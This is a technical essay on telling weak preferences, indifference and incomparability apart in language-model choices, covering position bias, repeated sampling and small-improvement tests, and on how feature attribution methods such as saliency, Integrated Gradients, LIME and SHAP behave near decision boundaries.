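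Balancing the order and labels doesn't always make answers to different questions agree, either. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found agreement of only 0.35 to 0.51 between families of forced-choice questions, even after correcting for position and letter. Huang's results may therefore depend on having asked about a definite course of action in a familiar kind of story.

### When the stance is close to zero

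Suppose a dilemma has a θ of 0.05, and the standard deviation between rating formats is 0.15, which is typical of Huang's results. If the results are normally distributed, about 37% of formats will favour the other course. The 0.05 is then an average of positive and negative results, and a different selection of formats might have made it negative.

Testing more formats could narrow the uncertainty, but it might only confirm that θ is almost exactly zero. The investigator would then have found a stable balance, which is no reason for one verdict over the other. If the model still gives a firm "yes", the wording, order or label may have broken the tie. When m is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a model with no stance gives one verdict 88% of the time in one form and the opposite verdict 88% of the time in the other.

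A clear stance isn't necessarily a determinate reason, because balancing the form of a question doesn't remove irrelevant content. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for the name Christopher Taylor persisted in a test that balanced the résumés and their order. In a crossed design that kept the names attached to the candidates, that preference would be measured as part of the model's stance. To find out whether the stance rests on something relevant, the investigator has to change the content too, for example by swapping the names, and measure θ again.

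## Telling a weak preference from indifference and from incomparability

When a model's stance is close to zero, the model may slightly prefer one option or be indifferent between the two. The options may also be incomparable, which here means that neither is better and they are not equally good. This definition includes Chang's parity. Repeatedly sampling the model's choice with the options in both orders can separate a weak preference from indifference. Slightly improving one option can help separate indifference from incomparability.

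### Repeated sampling in both orders

Yin and colleagues run each comparison in both orders, at temperature 0 and then many times at temperature 1, and sort the results into three classes.

| Preference | Choices at temperature 0 | Choices at temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option in both orders | That option more than half the time |
| Fragile | Whichever option is in the favoured position | One option more than half the time |
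| Indifferent | Whichever option is in the favoured position | Each option half the time |

A fragile preference is real but too weak to overcome the effect of position, as in the example of options worth 5 and 5.1, with a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. To imitate temperature 1, Yin and colleagues add random noise to the first-listed option, drawn uniformly from between −0.4 and 0.4. When the option worth 5 comes first, it scores 5.2 plus the noise, so it wins if the noise is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time. When the option worth 5.1 comes first, it scores 5.3 plus the noise, so it wins if the noise is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. The better option therefore wins 87.5% of the time from first place and 37.5% from second, or 62.5% overall, compared with 50% at temperature 0.

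Yin and colleagues applied the test to paint colours for a child's room, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B and one pair of colours from each of four quality tiers. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve comparisons, partly because the researchers had selected pairs in which neither colour consistently won. At temperature 1, with 600 runs per pair, eight of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant preference. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. The reported p-values for the colours match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would leave seven significant preferences. For résumés, five of twelve pairs showed a significant preference.

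All three models are now old. Yin and colleagues also tested the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, but only for the effect of position. At temperature 1, it chose the first-listed of the two best colours 91% of the time and the second-listed of the two worst 98% of the time. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gives newer evidence that position matters most in close calls. Models chose between two conflicting specifications of a task, written in different styles, and noticeably favoured the second-listed one only when the two styles were about equally popular.

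### How large a lead counts as a preference

With enough runs, an investigator can find a preference in almost any apparent tie, because indifference is defined as a share of exactly 50% and two different texts rarely get exactly equal probabilities. If a model chooses one colour 50.5% of the time, an investigator with about 78,000 independent runs has an 80% chance of finding a significant preference. An investigator with 600 runs of the same model will probably report indifference.

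The colour results show that a significant preference can be small. In nine of the twelve pairs, the split was no wider than 56% to 44%, and those nine included five of the eight significant preferences.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a lead would matter. Suppose an investigator treats any true share between 40% and 60% as a practical tie. With 600 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about four percentage points either side of the observed share. The intervals for the nine narrow splits fall entirely between 40% and 60%, so those splits would count as practical ties. The other three splits, from 61% to 65%, would not. The right range depends on the decision. An employer might ignore a 55% lean between two paint colours, but not between two job candidates if the same model screens thousands of people.

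### When a tie hides a preference

A strong position bias can also cause the opposite mistake, because it can produce an even split whatever the model prefers. GPT-4o-mini split exactly 50–50 between the two best résumés, but in the main tests it had always chosen the first-listed candidate in that tier, which gives each résumé half the wins when each is listed first equally often. In four of the seven résumé pairs without a significant preference, position had determined at least 99% of the choices in the main tests of the same model and tier.

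Suppose Wilson leads Harris by 0.5 in log-odds on the merits, and being listed first adds 6 to either one's log-odds. Wilson then wins 99.8% of the time when listed first and 0.4% when listed second, an average of 50.1%. Without the position effect, he would win 62% of the time. An investigator who can read the probabilities can recover the lead by averaging the log-odds across the two orders, as with the yes/no questions. An investigator who can only count choices would need roughly 13,000 runs, split evenly between the two orders, for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

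Both methods assume that position helps each option equally. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports that a judge's log-odds in the two orders had correlations of only 0.65 to 0.72. A constant bonus for first place would have left them perfectly correlated, so order must have affected some comparisons more than others. If two options are equally good but first place adds 0.3 to one and 0.1 to the other, the one with the larger bonus will win more often overall, and an investigator would classify this position effect as a fragile preference.

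### Choices between meaningless options

Even a large and stable lead isn't necessarily a preference based on reasons. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", with no purpose given and no correct answer. Each of the 30 pairs appeared in both orders at a temperature of 0.7.

The models' picks were far from random. They took the first-listed word 67.5% of the time. With both word orders combined, they still chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6% of answers, "smooth" over "rough" in 88.3% and "quiet" over "loud" in 87.1%. Word frequency in English explained little of these choices, since the models favored the more common word in only 19 of the 30 pairs. Other associations learned from text could still be responsible.

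An irrelevant sentence before the question could reverse these leads. A mention of black coffee raised the share of "bitter" from 10.1% to 99.8%. A mention of a bakery case had the opposite of the expected effect, cutting "sweet" from 90.3% to 38.3%.

These figures combine many models, so they don't show which individual models would count as having a robust preference. They do show that a lead can persist when the options are reordered, even if nothing in the question favours either answer. Neither a 90% lead between "sweet" and "bitter" nor a lead for the name Christopher Taylor is a determinate reason. The investigator also has to find out whether the choice responds to something that makes an option better.

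### The small-improvement test

If Wilson and Harris are equally good candidates, one more relevant certificate makes Wilson slightly better than he was, and so better than Harris. If he still isn't better than Harris, the two weren't equal to begin with. The same reasoning applies to Chang's example, in which adding whipped cream may not settle a choice between pie and sorbet. In his 2010 paper "Take the Sugar", the philosopher Caspar Hare describes attitudes of this kind as insensitive to mild sweetening.

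To apply the test to a model, the investigator should improve each candidate in turn.

| Original relation | After slightly improving Wilson | After slightly improving Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for Wilson | Wilson's lead grows | Wilson's lead shrinks or reverses |
| Equally good | Wilson leads | Harris leads |
| Incomparable | Possibly still no leader | Possibly still no leader |

The model must also prefer the improved Wilson to the original Wilson when it compares them directly. Otherwise, it may have overlooked the certificate or given it no weight.

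A bias toward the first-listed candidate can make a tie look like incomparability. If both candidates are worth 5 and being listed first adds 0.2, a model at temperature 0 still chooses the first-listed candidate in both orders after Wilson is raised to 5.1. The investigator therefore has to combine this test with repeated sampling, or read the probabilities.

Choice probabilities make the test more exact. Suppose a model chooses the improved Wilson over the original in 95% of runs, and splits 50–50 between the original Wilson and Harris. If each candidate had a single score and the noise was equally strong for all of them, the improved Wilson would have to beat Harris at least 95% of the time. This follows from strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two.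 If the improved Wilson beat Harris only 60% of the time, a single score with equal noise couldn't explain the model's choices.

*Utility Engineering* describes a rough version of the small-improvement test. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it always answered "A", whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. The paper interprets the "A" answers as expressing indifference. But these changes are so large that they would probably settle a choice between incomparable options too. A smaller change, such as raising the sum to $3,100, would be a better test. The model might also have slightly preferred the car to $3,000, since a stronger bias towards "A" would have produced the same answers.

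The paper's main evidence is that averaging results over the two option orders made the models' other choices easier to predict. But this would also happen if the tendency to pick a particular letter were only a bias, because averaging removes a bias whether or not it expresses anything.

### One hundred ladders of improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a much larger test of how models respond to improvements. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-level ladder. In one ladder from their slides, the original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes." The lowest level is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. After people and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, 100 remained.

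Each model then chose between each level and each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. Each comparison was run 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. As the ladder rises, the share of choices for the ladder's outcome should stay the same or increase. The monotonicity score is the percentage of the 3,000 resulting curves in which this share never falls.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
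|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and the middle-sized one scored highest of the three in both settings. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score overall, 80.1%, and the average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%.

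The models did recognise the improvements, choosing the better option about 97% of the time when they compared two levels of the same ladder directly. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models' choices are internally inconsistent. A model has circular preferences if it prefers the fifth level to the fourth, the fourth to the alligator, and the alligator to the fifth.

This isn't quite a test for incomparability, because a curve passes if it stays flat, so a model whose choices never responded to an improvement would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6's average curves were nearly flat, perhaps because the levels were too close together to change its choices, or because its choices were too firm to be changed. A curve that stayed near 50% while the model clearly distinguished the levels in direct comparisons would be better evidence of incomparability.

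### Are the dips only noise?

A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps, however slightly. If falls were independent and equally likely at each step, a score of 59.5% would mean that about one step in twelve went down. Most of the curves were close to a steady rise. The fit of the best one-directional curve to the data averaged 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Noise would also affect close calls far more than clear ones. If the true rate were 50% at all seven levels and the 20 runs were independent, chance alone would make the curve fall somewhere in all but about one in 550 cases. A curve at 0% or 100% throughout would always pass. A low score can therefore reflect many close comparisons rather than conflicting values.

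But the runs used temperature 0, where repeats of the same prompt are rarely independent. If position decided every choice, the rate would be exactly 50% at each level, and the curve would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also report that models usually made the same choice in nearly all 20 runs of a comparison. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain most of the dips. The researchers define two statistical checks that would help settle this, but do not report their results.

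Wording is a more plausible source of small dips. GLM-4.5's curve for happiness against the alligator fell twice, once between the third and fourth levels. The third level is a longer description of "mild, low-key happiness", while the fourth is the original phrase about a human being happy for ten minutes. Moving from the third to the fourth changes the length and style of the wording as well as the amount of happiness, which could be enough to lower the rate when the options are nearly tied.

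Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would have affected all subjects equally, whereas the scores were much lower for religion and personal freedom than for life and species. But noise affects close calls most, and a model may find more close calls in contested subjects. The comparison also relies on only one ladder for religion and three for personal freedom.

### Coherent values, unstable answers or several rankings

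These results bear on a wider dispute over whether language models have coherent preferences. *Utility Engineering* argues that they do, and more so as they become more capable. The study gave 23 models forced choices among 500 outcomes and fitted each outcome with an average value and an amount of noise. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) partly supports this view. In five models, preferences agreed across two measurement methods and predicted advice about donations, but had mixed effects on accuracy on other tasks.

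Critics reply that models' answers are too unstable to represent values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and others, 2025) argues this about survey questions. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on trade-offs in several categories. Only 8.3% of the 48 combinations of model and category showed meaningful coherence, and 54.2% showed no detectable preference structure.

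Some of the disagreement may come from how close the options were. Three outcomes from a varied list of 500 will often be far apart in value, so cycles should be rare even if a model is inconsistent when options are close. The ladders contain small steps, and a curve fails if any one step goes the wrong way. A model could therefore rank very different outcomes consistently without reliably ranking similar ones.

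In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose another explanation, that a model's choices may combine several rankings, each internally consistent. They had seven open models compare every pair in sets of 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than a single ranking with equal noise could explain, even when the prompt and order stayed the same.

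That finding doesn't by itself rule out the method in *Utility Engineering*, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Unequal noise can break strong stochastic transitivity, but under that method it can't produce a cycle of majority choices. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in gpt-oss-20b. When asked whom to sacrifice, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

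Chawla and colleagues then fitted up to five rankings per model and tested them on pairs they had held back. Several rankings often predicted those choices better than one, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The number needed varied by subject. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Different rankings don't always reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver's population.

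If this account is right, an even split can come from clear preferences in opposite directions. Suppose half of a model's runs give technical skill 70% of the weight and the other half give communication 70%. With the ratings used earlier, Wilson wins the first half by 7.1 to 5.9, and Harris wins the second half by the same score. If Wilson's communication rating rises from 5 to 5.5, he still loses the second half, by 7.1 to 6.25, so the split stays at 50–50. Repeated sampling would suggest indifference and the small-improvement test would suggest incomparability, even though every run had a clear winner.

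Nobody has independently confirmed that the fitted rankings exist inside the models, and Chawla and colleagues note that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. An investigator can look for a mixture of rankings in a particular decision by stating the weights in the prompt. If the model reliably picks Wilson under one set of weights and Harris under the other, it can rank the candidates once the prompt states what matters most. The original prompt didn't specify this, and the employer has to decide it.

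## What feature attributions report near a decision boundary

An employer who wants to know why a model chose Wilson can delete his engineering licence from the résumé and see whether the choice changes. Feature attribution does something similar for every part of the input at once, giving each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. Lenders and hospitals use the largest numbers to justify decisions. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, so a loan decision is the simplest example of how they work when the options are nearly tied.

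### A linear classifier with a margin of 0.1

Suppose a lender adds up eight contributions, each measured against a reference applicant whose own score is exactly zero. A positive total means approval.

| Supporting feature | Contribution | Opposing feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.8 | Existing debt | −2.2 |
| Years in the same job | +1.2 | Recent credit applications | −1.0 |
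| Savings | +0.8 | Size of the loan | −0.5 |
| Payment record | +0.3 | Short credit history | −0.3 |
| Total | +4.1 | Total | −4.0 |

The margin is 0.1, so the lender approves the loan. Removing a feature means giving it the reference applicant's value, so that it contributes nothing. Each of the four supporting features contributes more than 0.1, so removing any one of them would make the lender refuse the loan. Without the payment record, which contributes the least of the four, the total would be −0.2.

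A second applicant has the same four strengths but only 0.5 counting against approval, which gives a margin of 3.6. Removing any one strength would not change that decision. The lender would have to disregard income, job and savings together.

A close decision is hard to explain because too many features are decisive, so showing that one feature was decisive doesn't single it out. The lender can truthfully tell the first applicant that income was decisive, but so was the payment record, which contributed a sixth as much.

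The list of contributions also hardly changes when the decision does. If the first applicant had asked for a slightly larger loan, worth −0.7 instead of −0.5, the total would have been −0.1 and the lender would have refused. The three largest contributions would still have been debt, income and years in the job, so a lender that reports only those three would give the same explanation for an approval and a refusal. The decision isn't arbitrary, because the classifier weighs relevant factors the same way every time, but only the total shows how close the decision was.

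### Four ways to calculate an attribution

In a linear classifier, the contributions follow directly from the weights. Other models need a method for calculating them, and the oldest of the four main ones is gradient saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to show which areas of an image distinguish a class. It measures how fast the output f changes with each feature:

saliency of feature i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

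Saliency measures how fast the score changes with a feature, not how much the feature contributes to the score. If the lender adds 0.05 to the score for every thousand of income, the saliency of income is 0.05 for everyone, whatever they earn.

Saliency also fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the saliency is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

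IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions from this method always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to gradients. It makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

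Σ exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The exponential term gives more weight to copies close to the original, and σ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people in a background dataset. With d features, the attribution of feature i is

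φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In effect, SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the model's output when i is added. With 10 features there are 512 sets without feature i, and with 16 there are 32,768, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one solution of this form has a certain set of desirable properties, but it is unique only once someone has chosen how to fill in the missing features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method relies on some such choice, such as a baseline, a background dataset or a neighbourhood.

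For the lender's linear score, the choice of method makes little difference. If the applicant earns 76 thousand and the reference applicant earns 40 thousand, saliency and LIME give 0.05 per thousand, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP give 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, provided the background data average to the reference applicant.

Attribution methods can disagree when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, each with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

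### Which number the attributions add up to

Completeness applies to the model's score rather than the lender's decision. If the baseline is an average applicant whose score is 2, the attributions for the approved applicant with a score of 0.1 must add up to −1.9, so most of the explanation would count against a loan that the lender approved. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. A lender who only approves or refuses loans uses the score just to pick a label, and they note that completeness is most clearly desirable when people use the score as a number and not just to pick the top label.

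Saliency also depends on whether the output is a probability or the margin, because softmax makes probabilities most sensitive to the margin near 50%. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. The saliency of income is therefore about 25 times as large at 50% as at 99% if the output is a probability, but the same at both if the output is the margin.

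Integrated Gradients shows the same effect. If f is the probability of approval and the reference applicant is the baseline, income gets 45 percentage points for the first applicant and 24 for the second, although it contributed 1.8 to both scores. The first applicant's supporting features get 102 points in total and the opposing ones −100, to account for a rise in probability from 50% to 52.5%. The difference in income's attribution comes entirely from converting scores to probabilities, so it doesn't show that the classifier gives income more weight in close cases.

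Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the score before softmax, while LIME's designers fitted a linear model to probabilities. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that fitting LIME to logits changes what the coefficients mean, and it describes logits as further removed from the final decision than probabilities. With two classes, however, the margin is positive exactly when the probability is above 50%. Probabilities are better suited to showing how the lender's confidence would change, and margins to showing how the considerations weighed against each other.

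Explaining one class's score can also be misleading. Suppose the words "experienced engineer" in a job advertisement add 2 to the scores of both Wilson and Harris. An attribution for Wilson's score gives those words +2, but an attribution for the margin between the two scores correctly gives them 0.

Software that always explains the winning class switches from explaining the approval to explaining the refusal when the loan applicant's margin falls from 0.1 to −0.1. The sign of every attribution reverses, and debt replaces income as the largest reason in favour of the outcome, even though the underlying contributions have hardly changed. Explaining the margin between the same two classes on both sides of the boundary avoids this problem.

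### When the boundary bends

In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it points along the shortest route to a different decision. This need not hold for other models. Suppose a lender calculates

score = income − 4 × max(0, 1 − savings)

with both amounts in standardised units. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 1.5 scores 3. The gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings, because the penalty for low savings doesn't apply. This suggests that only a large fall in income could lead to a refusal. But the nearest point on the boundary is about 1.2 units away, at an income of 2.7 and savings of 0.3, and most of the distance is in savings.

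Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) explains that the gradient depends only on the region that contains the input. If the nearest piece of the decision boundary is in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular only to an imaginary extension of some other piece.

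They also prove a limit on the error. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary, n the vector perpendicular to the boundary there, and g(x) the gradient at the input. Then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x′‖

λ limits how quickly the gradient can change around x, and the boundary must be close enough for that limit to apply. If λ is 2, the gap is at most 0.1 when the boundary is 0.05 away, but could be as large as 2 when the boundary is 1 away. So the gradient is a better guide to the boundary when the boundary is close, unless the gradient changes sharply nearby. In the savings example, an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 0.3 scores 0.2. The gradient there is 1 for income and 4 for savings, which is exactly perpendicular to the nearest piece of the boundary.

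An input with a small margin can still be far from the decision boundary. The distance is roughly the margin divided by the size of the gradient, so it can be large where the score is nearly flat.

Wang and colleagues used this analysis to design two attribution methods. The Boundary-based Saliency Map takes the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead of at the input. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses that point as the baseline, so the explanation covers only the path from the boundary to the input.

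The loan classifier introduced earlier, with a score of 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1, shows how much the choice of baseline changes an explanation. The applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 10 has a margin of 0.10. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, Integrated Gradients gives +2.1 to income and −1.0 to debt. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, an income of 41.6 and a debt of 10.8, it gives +0.02 to income and +0.08 to debt. The two contributions no longer oppose each other, and they add up to the margin. They describe what separates this applicant from the nearest borderline one, rather than what counted for and against the loan. These attributions also depend on the units, because measuring debt in hundreds instead of thousands would change which boundary point is nearest.

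Wang and colleagues measured how much of each method's attribution fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects in 1,500 photographs. For an ordinary image classifier, the share was 54% with the boundary baseline, 50% with standard Integrated Gradients and 55% with a method that averages gradients over noisy copies. For a classifier trained to resist small malicious changes, the boundary baseline had a clearer lead, with 74% against 65% for standard Integrated Gradients and 62% for the averaging method. This training also makes boundaries smoother, and it greatly reduced the difference between ordinary and boundary-based attributions. However, the boxes show only where the objects are, so these shares don't measure how well an attribution identifies what the classifier used. The researchers also did not select photographs that were close calls.

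### LIME and the nearest boundary point

In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) build on an earlier finding that LIME's explanation of an input is close to its explanation of the nearest boundary point, even though LIME does not search for that point. They add that the explanation becomes unstable when several boundary points are about equally near. Each run uses different altered copies of the input, so it may reflect a different part of the boundary, where the slope can differ.

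They tested a simple rule that predicts a stable explanation if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than the nearest. They tested it with LIME and SHAP on 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets. They report that 89.2% of the explanations the rule predicted would be stable were stable, and that it identified 95.1% of all the stable ones. The proportions in their results table average about 92% and 91% instead, but either pair of figures supports the rule.

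The number of nearby boundary points is less clear evidence that the boundary is complicated. Logistic regression has a single flat boundary, but on the diabetes data the same search still found an average of 3.67 roughly equidistant boundary points. A flat boundary has one nearest point but many others almost as near, so the count depends partly on how the search samples them.

The study provides some evidence that explanations vary more near a decision boundary. For 94% of inputs, the explanation of the input varied less between runs than the explanation of its nearest boundary point.

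Later methods sample the boundary deliberately. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) present one such method, ABLE, as an improvement on LIME. ABLE starts with 150 points around the input. It nudges each one until the model's decision changes, then nudges it back until the decision reverses. This gives a pair of points, one on each side of the boundary, and ABLE fits its linear model to these pairs. When the input is far from the boundary, nearly all of LIME's copies of it may get the same decision, so they contain little information about where the decision changes.

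Across 18 combinations of dataset and network, the best version of ABLE matched the model's probabilities with an average R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.50 for LIME. But Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points drawn by its own sampling procedure, so the two figures don't come from the same test. ABLE's advantage may be smaller when a decision is nearly tied, because LIME's altered copies of the input already fall on both sides of the boundary.

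### Uncertainty where the boundary is complicated

An explanation can be repeatable and still not apply to a very similar case, and rerunning it would not reveal the problem. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi et al., 2022) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. Cholesterol is the most important feature for one patient and sodium for the other, because the decision boundary winds between them.

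Their method, GPEC, estimates how much one person's explanation reveals about another's. It samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distance between them, d, along the boundary instead of in a straight line. The similarity of two boundary points is exp(−λd), where λ is a setting (unrelated to Wang and colleagues' λ). With λ = 1, two points joined by a straight stretch of boundary of length 1 have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds between them and the path has length 3, the similarity falls to 0.05.

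GPEC then compares two people by averaging these similarities over the boundary points near each. If a person's explanation has few similar neighbours, its uncertainty is high. GPEC adds the variation from rerunning the explainer, so the final estimate covers both the shape of the boundary and the explainer's sampling.

Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity between any two inputs. They also trained models with increasing penalties for complexity, which should make boundaries simpler. On a dataset of German credit applicants, GPEC's average uncertainty estimate fell from 2.67 to 0.25. The estimate from BayesSHAP, which reflects only the explainer's own uncertainty, stayed at about 0.02. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, GPEC's estimate barely changed.

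These tests show that GPEC responds to the complexity of the decision boundary, but not that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong. GPEC also doesn't measure how nearly tied a decision is. An applicant with a margin of 0.1 near a straight boundary could get a lower uncertainty estimate than an applicant with a margin of 1 near a winding boundary.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) test an explanation by keeping only the features it selects, hiding the rest, and then revealing a few of the hidden ones at random. The stability rate is how often the prediction stays the same. In one photograph, the parts that LIME selected were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more parts changed the answer to "coral reef".

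In a simplified setting, the stability rate is provably at least 1 − Q/γ, where γ is the score's distance from the decision boundary and Q depends on how strongly the hidden features can affect the output. If Q is 0.05, the guaranteed rate is 90% at a distance of 0.5 and 50% at 0.1, and it falls to zero at 0.05. The true rate may be higher, and about 150 random trials are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence.

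The formula uses the partly hidden input's distance from the decision boundary, which can make a close call look clear. If an explanation keeps only the first loan applicant's four strengths, the score is 4.1 and the approval looks secure, although the full application passed by only 0.1.

### Rerunning SHAP on the same decision

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on each decision of a fixed model, drawing a different sample of 100 background people each time. They used four datasets and five kinds of model. In one case, a neural network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three most important features. Another run on the same prediction listed savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

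The table shows how often the single most important feature changed for that type of network.

| Dataset | People | Top feature differed in at least one of five runs | Top feature differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of uncertain predictions (probabilities between 40% and 60%) and confident ones (at least 90% or at most 10%). The explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions. But they also varied for confident ones, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several kinds of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions.

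The steepness of the probability curve near 50% can't change the order of features, because it enlarges every attribution and its sampling error in the same proportion. The order more likely changes because, near a bend in the model's boundary, replacing a few features with a background person's values can have very different effects depending on whose values are used. The study doesn't test this explanation.

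Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for confident predictions are small and close together, so slight sampling errors can reorder them. This explanation requires the errors to shrink less than the gaps between the features' attributions do. They didn't measure those gaps within individual explanations, but their other results fit the suggestion. Even when the top features changed between two runs, the overall distance between the runs' attributions almost never exceeded what their random benchmark produced.

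Feature rankings can also be nearly tied. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.050 and 0.048, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The weaker feature will rank higher in 39% of runs. Using 16 times as many samples cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, but the weaker feature will still rank higher in 13% of runs.

Features can change order whatever the margin of the decision. The first loan applicant's decision was very close, but the supporting features, at 1.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, would keep their order despite errors of 0.05. Four features worth about 1.0 each would often change places, even in an approval with a margin of 3.6.

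### Telling the sources of instability apart

Sampling is the easiest source of variation to identify, because the explanation changes when nothing else does. LIME samples altered copies near the input, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes. SHAP samples background people and, when there are many features, sets of features. More computation reduces the variation. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background people and in 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, which has only eight features, using every set of features and the whole training set as background removed almost all the variation.

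Replacing the random sample with a compact summary of the background data also makes explanations more repeatable, but they can consistently differ from the explanation based on the full data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations based on a summary had different top three features from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples.

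An investigator who changes the input to see how the attributions change needs to subtract this sampling variation, just as one measuring a flip rate needs a retest baseline. Patel (2026) did this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* for 120 people in an income-prediction task, replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in all six versions of the test, but LIME's did in only two. Without the baseline, LIME's changes in the other four versions would have looked like effects of the age bands.

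The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, while between 45% and 94% kept the same class but had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age. So an unchanged decision is no evidence that its explanation is unchanged. Some of these changes in attribution were probably correct, however, because the model uses age and the coarsest bands changed a 45-year-old's age to 67. The ranking of features hardly changed.

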